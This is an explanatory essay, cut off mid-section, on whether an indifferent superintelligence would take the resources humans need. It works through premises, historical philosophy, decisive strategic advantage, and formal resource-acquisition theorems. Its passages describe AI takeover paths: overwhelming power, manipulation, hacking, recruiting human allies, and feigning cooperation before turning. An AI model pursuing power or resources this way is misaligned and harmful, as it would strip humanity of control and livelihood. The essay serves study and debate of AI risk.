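# Would a superintelligence take what humans live on? The gap in power, indifference and competition for resources

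## The argument that an indifferent AI would take what humans need

Some researchers fear that an AI far more capable than humans would destroy humanity without meaning any harm, by diverting the matter, energy and space people live on to other uses. The best-known statement of this fear comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that such an AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but "you are made ...". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review*, takes this to mean that the AI would wipe people out as a by-product of pursuing whatever it does value.

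The AI in Yudkowsky's passage has molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) or some equally fast way of making things, and can use it to rearrange all the matter in the solar system. He argued that this rearrangement kills people unless the AI considers the effects on living things when it chooses its plans. The claim is narrower than its fame suggests, because Yudkowsky did not predict that every powerful AI would behave this way. The same chapter describes a friendly AI with the same tools, able to solve any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or thinking creatively.

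People need farmland, water, breathable air and a tolerable temperature. An AI that took these away would kill people even if it left every human body alone. The argument therefore depends little on the atoms in human bodies, which are a tiny share of the Earth's resources.

### The four premises

The argument comes apart into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Power: the AI can take what humans use.
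2. Use: more resources serve the AI's goals.
3. Net gain: taking those resources yields more than it costs.
4. Lack of concern: the AI does not value humans enough to forgo the gain.

Conclusion: the AI takes what humans live on, and humans lose the conditions of life.

An everyday case has the same structure. A firm wants to build a house in a field, and there is an ant nest where the foundations should go. The ants cannot stop an excavator from digging through the nest (Power). The firm needs that ground for the house (Use). Digging through the nest takes no longer than digging anywhere else, whereas moving the house would mean new drawings and a lost week (Net gain). Nobody on the site cares enough about ants to pay for new drawings (Lack of concern). So the excavator destroys the nest, although nobody had anything against the ants and the driver may never have noticed them.

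The nest would survive if any one of these facts were different. It might lie under rock that the excavator cannot break, however much the firm wants the ground. The house might be going up in the next field, in which case the firm would have no use for this one. The ground might be so boggy that building there would cost more than the plot is worth. Or the client might be fond of ants and pay to have the house built three metres further along.

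A fine for destroying nests would also save the ants, by making Net gain false. The builder would care no more about ants than before, but destroying the nest would now cost more. Someone stronger than the builder has to impose the fine, because the ants cannot. Net gain therefore depends partly on what the following sections call the power gap, the difference between what the AI can take or change and what humans together can prevent, punish or escape. The wider the gap, the fewer losses humans can impose on an AI that takes from them. Whatever humans do, taking would still use up energy and time, for example in mining and transport, so Power alone does not establish Net gain.

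Net gain and Lack of concern also belong together, because the AI in the argument weighs one against the other. Let *G* be what the AI gains by taking the resources, *C* what the taking costs it, and *V* the value it places on what humans would lose. It takes them if

*G* − *C* > *V*.

An AI that is wholly indifferent to people has *V* = 0, so any net gain, however small, is enough reason for it to take what they need. Once *V* is above zero, the choice depends on how the AI's concern for people compares with the gain, and a small concern can outweigh a small gain. Much of the disagreement over the argument is about how large the concern and the gain would be.

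Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of statements and asked which he would deny. One was that an AI that wants paperclips need not hate anyone, since "leaving you alive represents an opportunity cost", which is the value of whatever one gives up by leaving a thing unused. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the paperclip statement and those grouped with it too full of jargon to judge, but took them to mean roughly the same thing. They do not, because someone can agree that niceness is not automatic, and so that Lack of concern could be true of some AI, without accepting Power, Use or Net gain.

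A building site destroys one ant nest, but the ants in the next field survive, so the comparison illustrates only a local loss. To deprive all of humanity of what it lives on, an AI would have to use an enormous amount of resources or use something everyone shares, such as the atmosphere or sunlight. If it took only one more valley, that would be a disaster for the people living there, but not for everyone. The comparison also leaves out that people design AI systems, whereas ants did not design the builder, so people have at least some chance to shape what those systems value.

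Refuting one of the premises defeats only this argument. An AI with no use for the resources humans need might still kill people because they could switch it off or build a rival to it. A section below covers this separate danger.

### Superintelligence, goals and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans, and humanity's combined efforts, at nearly every task that matters for getting things done. This definition covers only the AI's abilities, but every premise except Power depends on what the AI would try to do with them.

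Philosophers distinguish an agent's final goals, which it values for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Its instrumental goals would include getting computers, electricity and the metal to build more computers. Bostrom remarks that people do not normally have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, but do so to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about. An AI could likewise take over farmland because it was useful, without having a drive to do so.

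A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, described the problem in Toronto in November 2026. He said the central difficulty is that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Developers train their models partly on people's ratings of the answers, and Hinton added that a system that produces answers people like may or may not be pursuing the goals its makers intended.

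An AI can be misaligned, in that it has the wrong goals, and still care about people to some degree. An AI that does exactly what its developers want may also care nothing for anyone else, if the developers wanted that. The argument depends on lack of concern, which most of its proponents expect to arise from misalignment.

Takeover means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the future of Earth's civilisation. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training on human ratings just described, described takeover more vividly at the same Toronto event, the Hinton Lectures. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports him speaking of AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots", and that anyone would be as powerless to stop as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. Such systems would already have Power in the sense of the first premise, but that does not by itself mean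 extinction. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or shortly afterwards if humans could no longer maintain a habitable environment. He thought that even a takeover that killed nobody would more or less end human self-determination.

### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky and Soares

The argument grew out of a 1965 proposal by the mathematician I. J. Good that machines would one day be clever enough to make themselves cleverer, and would then leave human intelligence far behind. Good gave a reason to expect a gap in power but said little about what the machines would do with that power. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came closer to this argument when he speculated that an AI set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the task.

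*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is the first systematic treatment and appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. Omohundro presented it in a talk the following month, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses a chess-playing robot as its example. The argument starts with any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Such a system has reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps it for the rest of its existence. Improving itself includes removing inconsistencies in its preferences, because they waste resources: someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. The result approaches the rational agent of economics textbooks, which ranks outcomes consistently and acts for the best one it can get. For almost any ranking,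 more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) allow a better outcome. Harm to others does not affect the system's choices unless its goal takes that harm into account, so a robot that values only chess would steal resources to play more chess.

Omohundro defined the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This definition leaves room for designers to build systems without them, and the paper ends with advice on how to do so.

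Yudkowsky's chapter came out in the same year and focused more on power. He thought a sharp jump in machine intelligence was the most likely course, though he admitted that he could offer no precise calculation. He also had a reason for assuming overwhelming power that did not depend on this forecast. An engineer who assumes the worst finds the flaws in a design, and on this view an AI that would hurt people if it had magical powers is badly designed, whether or not it ever gets them. This is a sensible rule for engineers, but it is not evidence that an actual AI would have such powers, and readers can easily confuse the two when the "made of atoms" sentence is quoted on its own. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later MIRI paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, has a separate section on motive, headed "Indifference, Not Malice", which says that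 people need scarce resources to survive and that AIs may have other uses for those resources.

Bostrom's 2012 paper gave the argument the form that philosophers now discuss, by separating two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and survival. Together they imply that we cannot safely assume a superintelligence calculating pi would leave humanity alone. Bostrom observes in a footnote that human beings might be threats to it and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". He thinks early good behaviour would prove little, because the AI might cooperate for as long as that produced more decimals of pi, then turn on people once it expected to produce more by destroying them.

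Bostrom hedged all this more than those who later retold it. The orthogonality thesis, as he states it, is about which minds are possible, not how likely developers are to build them. His clearest case is a superintelligence without serious rivals. He wrote that competition among several complicates the reasoning in ways that nobody yet fully understood. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both theses to a general readership.

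The most uncompromising version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published in September 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), its central claim is that humans lose control of superhuman AI by default. Online notes to the fifth chapter, *Its Favorite Things*, answer a long list of hopeful objections with two points. The first is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI would gain by replacing them with something else. The second is that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. These are Net gain and Lack of concern, and the argument relies on them much more than it did in 2008. A warning about AI built without enough care had become a forecast about any superintelligence built with methods like today's.

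### AI in late 2026 and the main camps

No existing system is a superintelligence. The evaluation nonprofit METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human testers take to do them. In METR's original results, this "time horizon" doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The models' judgement lags behind. Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Christiano nonetheless told the Toronto audience that there is "a high risk" of takeover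 within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows the work.

Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, think an indifferent superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity. Some people accept that it could take everything and would have a use for it, but still expect humans to survive, because very slight concern for them, or some advantage to the AI in keeping them, might outweigh the gain. Sceptics doubt that such an AI would seek so much. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence to include steering the world, when an economist can understand markets without directing them.

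## What kind of gap in power matters

As Reason's example of the economist suggests, being cleverer than others and being able to take and hold what they have are separate advantages. People often mix in a third difference, in stakes, where one side has little to lose in a dispute and the other could lose everything. An AI and humanity could differ in any one of these ways without differing in the other two.

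### Cognition, power and stakes

A brilliant prisoner has a cognitive advantage over her guards but no advantage in power. She may understand more than all of them together, but they control the door, the light and the food. Her life is at stake, while the guards risk at most their jobs. Her intelligence begins to matter once she can talk to someone, because a guard who trusts her might open the door.

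A bull can kill a farmer who comes within reach of its horns, even though it has no idea what the farmer is planning. But the farmer still keeps the bull behind a fence and chooses the day it dies, because the farmer has wire, a lorry and thousands of years of other people's knowledge about cattle.

Suppose a state wants to build a reservoir by flooding a valley where a tribe of four hundred people lives. The state has enough people, money and guns to take the valley and keep it, even though its officials are no cleverer than the tribe. The reservoir is a minor project for the state, but the tribe would lose its homes and its food. Tribes in this position sometimes survive because a court, a newspaper or a foreign government takes their side. Against a superintelligence, humanity as a whole would have no outsider to turn to, except perhaps other AIs.

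Unlike the prisoner and the bull, the state can take what people live on, and it does not need to be more intelligent than they are to do so. Superior intelligence matters to the argument as one possible way to gain power.

Having more at stake can help the weaker side, because people who could lose everything will accept terrible losses to make taking from them less worthwhile. Suppose the valley is worth $10 million to the state, and the tribe can do $15 million of damage to what the state builds there. The state would do better to build elsewhere. But if the tribe can do only $1 million of damage, the state will still build in the valley, however desperate the tribe is.

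### Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier on unequal strength

Philosophers asked how unequal strength affects peace and justice long before anyone worried about AI. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are equal enough that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others in the same danger. This equality makes life without a government dangerous, since any two people who want the same thing can each hope to get it. It also gives everyone a reason to make peace. Hobbes listed the fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace.

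A plot would fail against an opponent that could read the conspirators' messages, and an alliance would fail against one stronger than everybody who might join. Hobbes considered such an opponent in a later chapter, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, where he wrote that if any man had had irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule at his own discretion. He used this to explain God's right to rule, which he derived from God's power rather than from gratitude that creatures owe their creator. By the same logic, having made a superintelligence would not entitle humans to its obedience. Hobbes's irresistible man defends his subjects as well as ruling them, so the passage is about domination and does not predict destruction.

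In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species living among us that was rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us, or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought these creatures would have to hand over whatever we wanted. Only compassion would restrain us, and it would oblige us to treat them gently. We would not owe them justice, and they could have no property that we had to respect. Hume believed that rules of justice exist because they are useful to a society, and that a society requires some degree of equality, so those who can take anything without suffering for it have no use for such rules.

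If a superintelligence had the position of power that Hume gave humans, only compassion would restrain it. Hume could assume the stronger party had some compassion because it was human, but the premise of Lack of concern is that a superintelligence has none, or too little.

Hume thought animals were plainly in the same position as his imagined species. Europeans had been tempted to imagine that American Indians were too, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity towards them. In many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery, but Hume wrote that women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance and share in the rights of society. The weaker side is less helpless than his imagined species if it can win over some of the stronger side.

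David Gauthier drew a similar line in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). On his theory, moral rules are the constraints that rational, self-interested people would accept because everyone who accepts them benefits. This agreement excludes anyone whose cooperation doesn't benefit others, and Gauthier accepted that this leaves out animals and some severely disabled people.

Many philosophers think this conclusion discredits the theory. A people that loses its weapons overnight still has a claim not to be robbed, but under this theory it would lose protection just when it needs it most. Brian Barry, in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), held that just terms are those nobody could reasonably reject, whatever their bargaining strength. Allen Buchanan argued in 1990 that basic rights can rest on a being's own needs and capacities rather than on its ability to help or harm others. Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers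 of Justice* (2006) treats disabled people and animals as central cases that theories of mutual advantage get wrong.

If these critics are right, a superintelligence would wrong people by taking what they live on, however weak they were. But the wrongness of taking it would not stop an AI that didn't care about doing right. Hume and Gauthier matter to the argument even if they were mistaken about duty, because they identified which restraints disappear when one side no longer needs or fears the other.

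### What the Power premise requires

The Power premise requires a gap so wide that humans can't prevent the AI from taking what they live on, punish it for doing so, or flee. Prevention includes locks, armies and the off switch. A believable threat of punishment may be enough to deter the AI. Fleeing means moving somewhere to live on something the AI has not taken. A band of hunters can move to the next valley when a stronger people arrives, but humans on Earth would have nowhere to move if an AI took the atmosphere.

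*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's book, separates this premise from the premises about goals. It states the premise as the AI having both the cognitive and the physical means to take control of any resource on Earth. The physical means need a separate argument because, as the brilliant prisoner shows, one can have great intelligence without them.

The AI also has to keep what it takes. An AI that wrecked civilisation and its own power supply together would kill people without gaining any resources. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a level of capability that is enough to cause a catastrophe, whether or not the AI could go on to dominate the world. Such an AI would be a grave danger, but it might not be able to keep the resources it took, which the argument about resources requires.

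### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary for a reading group on his book. The gap required changes over time, and the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

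Whether a project gets this far depends largely on its lead over the next one. In some historical cases Bostrom considered, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of a few months matters little when progress is slow, but if AI improved fast enough, one project could reach superintelligence while a rival a few months behind was still far less capable.

Bostrom measures an AI's advantage against humanity and its institutions because the AI would have to overcome them. He lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the next summary in the series, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that outdoes every single doctor and lawyer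 may still be unable to defeat an army or stop a power company from disconnecting it. Much of what humans can do comes from such organisations and from knowledge built up over generations. A reader in the same discussion remarked that people 20,000 years ago could do very little by modern standards, although human intelligence has changed far too little since then to explain the difference.

Clear historical examples of a decisive strategic advantage are rare. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader suggested that the United States might have dominated the world after 1945 if it had attacked Soviet cities while it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its factories, in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

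The American case also shows that an advantage can go unused. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that stop humans from exploiting such an advantage would not stop an AI. Most people, for example, would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might. Christian Tarsney (2025) uses formal methods in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and finds that the usefulness of power for almost any goal predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

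Christiano doubted in 2014 that a small group could get so far ahead. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, he argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that the team would not need half the world economy, that controlling a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough, and that the team could also steal. Christiano answered that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it rob the world.

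His figure depends on the starting budget. A developer would need a 10,000-fold gain to reach ten trillion dollars from one billion, but only a hundredfold gain from a hundred billion. In any case, takeover does not require a small group, and by 2026 Christiano considered the risk of takeover high.

### Doubts that intelligence yields power

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis challenged the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had traced humanity's rise to a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain. Davis pointed out that a much larger increase before humans appeared had produced nothing similar. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. He did not believe that it could easily outsmart eight billion people who objected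 to being enslaved or exterminated. He also wanted ordinary, well-understood programs to run the power grid and nuclear weapons, and any robot that might try to preserve itself to have an off switch it could not block.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* argues that an AI need not be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage over humans. Humans have such an advantage over chimpanzees despite the limits of human power, and in Bostrom's comparison, the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas. Davis had remarked that running faster only saves time. MIRI replied that the time saved could be enormous. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a human scientist could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years' worth in a day. MIRI concedes that thinking speed would matter less if a discovery required a huge new particle accelerator, and that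 humans would then find it easier to monitor the AI.

Human slowness could also widen the gap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. It predicts that this will speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development, where experiments take time. It compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments and courts would still work at their old pace, so people might have the means to prevent something but decide too late to use them.

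Thinking faster helps most on problems that don't involve an opponent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates technical problem-solving from "strategic competence", the ability to anticipate how opponents will respond and to adapt when a plan fails. Anyone who describes an AI defeating human resistance has to explain why it would have this second ability. It is fair to ask this of writers who infer an AI's success in conflict directly from its success in science. A superintelligence as defined here would have strategic competence, but it would not necessarily have factories or weapons.

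In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split intelligence into capability and power. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. Their forecast depends on people continuing to withhold power from AI systems even when handing it over would be profitable.

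AI also depends on people for physical work. In a comment, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quoted a passage listing several jobs that few if any robots could do, such as repairing overhead power lines and replacing failing servers. While that remains true, an AI that killed the repair crews would soon lose its electricity. The reader expected robots to learn these jobs soon and proposed banning such robots so that computers would still need people.

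Power could also come from numbers. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, argues that AIs no smarter than people could win if they quickly came to rival human civilisation in population and resources. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who attack us using only the internet. Like the prisoner, these AIs would need someone physically present to act for them.

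The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires suggest how an AI might get human help. Readers of Grace's summary argued over whether a few hundred soldiers had defeated millions, given that disease had killed many of the defenders and many local rebels had joined the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied that an AI would have local allies too. He said its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice. The conquests are weak evidence about AI, but they show that an attacker can benefit from its opponent's large population by recruiting allies from it.

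### Whether many AIs would check one another

AIs could together far surpass humanity without any one of them having a decisive advantage. Grace notes that copies of the same AI might work for different owners all over the world, as usually happens with a new technology. Omohundro based a proposal on this idea in a talk at Stanford in October 2007. Humans probably could not monitor faster-thinking AIs, he said, "but AIs could monitor AIs". He imagined a constitution that humans and AIs would all follow, with each having an interest in stopping anyone who broke it.

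One reply is that a balance between AIs may not last. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues from historical cases that one side can pull decisively ahead even when progress is gradual. He calls this an argument by analogy, and at best one argument among many.

A stable balance might not protect humans either. AIs of roughly equal strength would have Hobbes's reasons to make agreements with one another, but those reasons would not extend to humans who could neither help nor hurt them. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European governments that were wary of one another agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state took part. Omohundro's constitution would protect people only if enough of the AIs wanted to enforce the parts that concerned humans. A single AI that cared about people could help protect them if it was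 strong enough to punish the others for harming them.

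## Indifference defined, and why it does not protect

Indifference alone would not stop a superintelligence from taking what people live on. Someone with no interest in the garden next door usually leaves it alone because he already has a garden, digging up another would be hard work, and the owner would call the police. He would have the same reasons to leave it alone if he disliked flowers a little, so the garden's safety doesn't depend on his indifference.

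### Hatred, carelessness and exploitation

An agent is indifferent to something if its evaluation of outcomes does not depend on what happens to that thing. For an AI that is indifferent to humans, *V* is zero in the inequality *G* − *C* > *V*, where *G* − *C* is the AI's net gain and *V* is the value it places on what humans would lose.

Hatred makes *V* negative. A man who poisons his neighbour's well when he has plenty of water himself buys the poison only to make the neighbour suffer. He is willing to lose money to do this, so a fine that would stop an indifferent man may not stop him. An indifferent agent stops once the harm no longer brings it a net gain, and it has no reason to pursue people who have nothing it can use and pose no threat to it.

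A careless agent has some concern, so its *V* is above zero, but it acts on that concern badly. Suppose a farmer mowing a hay meadow kills a fawn lying in the long grass. He is sorry, and if someone had warned him, he would have walked the meadow first and saved the fawn. An indifferent farmer given the same warning would keep mowing, because the walk takes twenty minutes and earns him nothing. Better information can correct carelessness but not indifference, so an indifferent superintelligence might understand human needs better than any doctor and still ignore them.

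The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, an article on when people may cause harm as a side effect of doing good, assumes that agents who regret a harm will tend to avoid it or keep it small. It also reports the political philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that such agents must be willing to accept extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm. An indifferent agent has no concern for others, so it gives up nothing to protect them.

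The victim may suffer equally in all these cases. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, imagines someone treading on his hand. It may hurt just as much if the person was trying to help him as if the person acted out of contemptuous disregard or a wish to injure him, though he would feel a resentment in the last two cases that he would not feel in the first. The argument about resources concerns the injury, so it does not depend on whether anyone could sensibly resent an AI.

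In *A Neo-Marxist class analysis*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2004) distinguishes exploitation from a form of oppression in which the stronger group does not need the weaker one. In both, the stronger group prospers by shutting the weaker out of something valuable, such as land. Exploiters also live off the work of the people they have shut out, so they need those people alive. European settlers in southern Africa took the land and then depended on Africans as tenant farmers, farm labourers and miners. Settlers in North America took the land but did not depend on Native American labour, which Wright argues made a strategy of genocide possible when Native Americans resisted.

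Exploitation, Wright writes, "imposes constraints on the exploiter". The two regions he compares differed in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the distinction better than it proves a cause. If he is right, people would be safer with an AI that exploited them than with one that had no use for them, but only while it needed their work. Real cases also mix these motives. When a group dispossesses people it doesn't need, Wright expects it to develop an ideology that justifies the killing, so contempt may follow the taking as well as cause it.

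Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms describes an AI that uses people without exploiting them in Wright's sense, because it uses their bodies as material and does not need them alive. The philosopher Warren Quinn, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, called this kind of harm "direct agency", in which an agent deliberately involves its victims in something because their involvement serves its purpose. An AI that covered all farmland with solar panels would harm people indirectly, since its plan would work just as well if nobody lived there. Quinn thought direct harm needs more justification than indirect harm, but an indifferent agent could do either.

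### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when an agent would leave a region alone. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was then a doctoral student at Berkeley and an associate of MIRI, and Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director. They say their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is useful mainly because its assumptions are explicit, so a critic can accept or reject them one at a time.

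Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their theorems to predict that an agent will take resources, but not how it will do so. They use an example from chess to answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. A novice playing against a powerful chess program cannot guess its next move but can be almost certain of losing.

The universe in the model consists of *n* separate regions, each in some state. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for every region, and a region's next state depends on its current state and the action chosen for it.

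The agent divides its resources among the regions. An action may need resources, and it may produce new ones. A resource is anything that lets the agent do more, including machines, techniques, energy and matter. Regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources. For example, the agent can use steel from one region to build a machine in another, but smoke from one region cannot drift into another.

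When the last step is over, the agent adds up the values it gives to the final states of all the regions:

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total. Call the region where humans live *h*. The agent is indifferent to *h* if

*U*ₕ(*s*) = *U*ₕ(*s*′) for every pair of states *s* and *s*′.

In other words, *h* adds the same number to the total whether it contains forests and cities or bare rock. This is the definition of indifference given above, applied to a region. The agent does not value *h* for its own sake, but it may still act there. Its only reason to do so is to get resources that it can use elsewhere.

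### Cheap lunches and the three theorems

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action "null" if it yields no new resources. A "cheap lunch" in a region is a series of actions that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra ones. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

The term "cheap lunch" is meant to cover things that give back at least what they use, such as solar panels, which take energy to make and later collect more. Strictly, the definition requires every step to give back what went into it, so a panel fits only if one step is long enough to cover both building it and recovering the energy. A cheap lunch is "compatible" with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy leaves idle or has already assigned to the region where it takes place.

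**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to *h*, and there is a cheap lunch in *h* that is compatible with some optimal strategy. Then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from *h*.

This holds because the lunch borrows only spare resources and returns them, so the agent can still do everything it had planned elsewhere, and the other regions end up in the same states as before. Region *h* may end up in a different state, but that does not change the total. The strategy with the lunch therefore scores as well as the strategy without it. If the lunch is free, meaning it needs no resources, this is true whatever the agent values in the other regions, because the lunch is compatible with every strategy.

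A tie means only that nobody can rely on the agent to leave *h* alone. To show that it will take something, we also need the resources to be useful. Let *u* be the best score the agent can get across all the other regions without any resources from *h*. Let *b* be a strategy for those regions that uses the resources from a compatible cheap lunch in *h*, and let *U*(*b*) be its score there.

**Theorem 2.** If the agent is indifferent to *h* and *U*(*b*) > *u*, then every optimal strategy takes resources from *h*.

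Because the agent is indifferent, *h* always contributes the same constant *k* to its total. A strategy that takes nothing from *h* scores at most *u* + *k*. Taking the lunch and following *b* scores *U*(*b*) + *k*, which is more, so a strategy that takes nothing cannot be the best.

The last theorem allows the agent to care somewhat about the region *h*. Let Δ*u*ₕ be the difference between the values the agent gives to the best and worst states of *h*, which is the most it could lose by changing the region.

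**Theorem 3.** If *U*(*b*) > *u* + Δ*u*ₕ, then every optimal strategy takes resources from *h*.

Even if the lunch leaves *h* in the state the agent likes least, the agent gains more elsewhere than it loses in *h*. This is the inequality *G* − *C* > *V* again, where *U*(*b*) − *u* is the net gain *G* − *C* and Δ*u*ₕ is the largest possible value of *V*.

"Takes resources" can mean very little. An agent that put one solar panel on one roof in *h* would satisfy all three theorems. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He finds it neither surprising nor threatening that a superintelligence would sometimes move resources out of the human region, since most decision-makers can and should sometimes move resources. The theorems do not establish the alarming claim that it would move enough to disempower humanity permanently.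 Whether it would do so depends on how much there is to take and whether the agent ever has enough.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which the agent takes almost everything. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for a part that is disordered and no longer usable. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent's score is the number of 1s in each region times that region's weight, added up across all regions.

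Suppose there are three regions with four bits each. Humans live in *h*, which reads 0101, and the agent gives it weight 0. The other two regions have weight 1 and read 0000 and 0011. The agent starts with no energy and a score of 2.

If the agent leaves *h* alone, it has to get its energy by burning bits that could have earned it points. It does best to burn three of the six 0s in the outer regions and use the energy to flip the other three, which gives it five 1s and a score of 5. If it burned a fourth 0, it would have only two left to flip. Burning a 1 to flip a 0 would lose one point and gain one.

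If it burns *h*, it gets four units of energy from the human bits. It then burns one outer 0 for a fifth unit and flips the remaining five, for a score of 7.

| Human bits burned | Outer 0s burned | Units of energy | Outer 0s flipped to 1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The agent gains one point for every two human bits it burns. It can use one of the two units they yield to avoid burning an outer 0, and the other to flip that 0 to a 1. Burning the human bits changes *h* from 0101 to XXXX, which does not affect the score.

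Other numbers give similar results. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an indifferent agent will burn all the bits in *h*, or all but one, if the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as *h* has bits. Suppose an optimal strategy left two human bits unburned. If a 0 remained in a region the agent cared about, the agent could burn one of the human bits to flip it. If no 0s remained, the agent must have burned at least one bit in those regions. It could have burned a human bit instead and, if the bit it saved was a 0, burned the other human bit to turn it into a 1. Either way the agent could have scored more, so the strategy was not optimal.

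Concern for the human region could prevent this. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of *V* points if *h* is still 0101 at the end. Leaving *h* alone now scores 5 + *V*, and burning it still scores 7, so the agent spares the region only if *V* is more than 2. With a bonus of 1.9, it would burn the region even though it would prefer an intact one if everything else were equal. How much concern an actual superintelligence would need depends on how much it would give up by sparing humans, which a later section estimates.

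### Why plenty elsewhere is not enough

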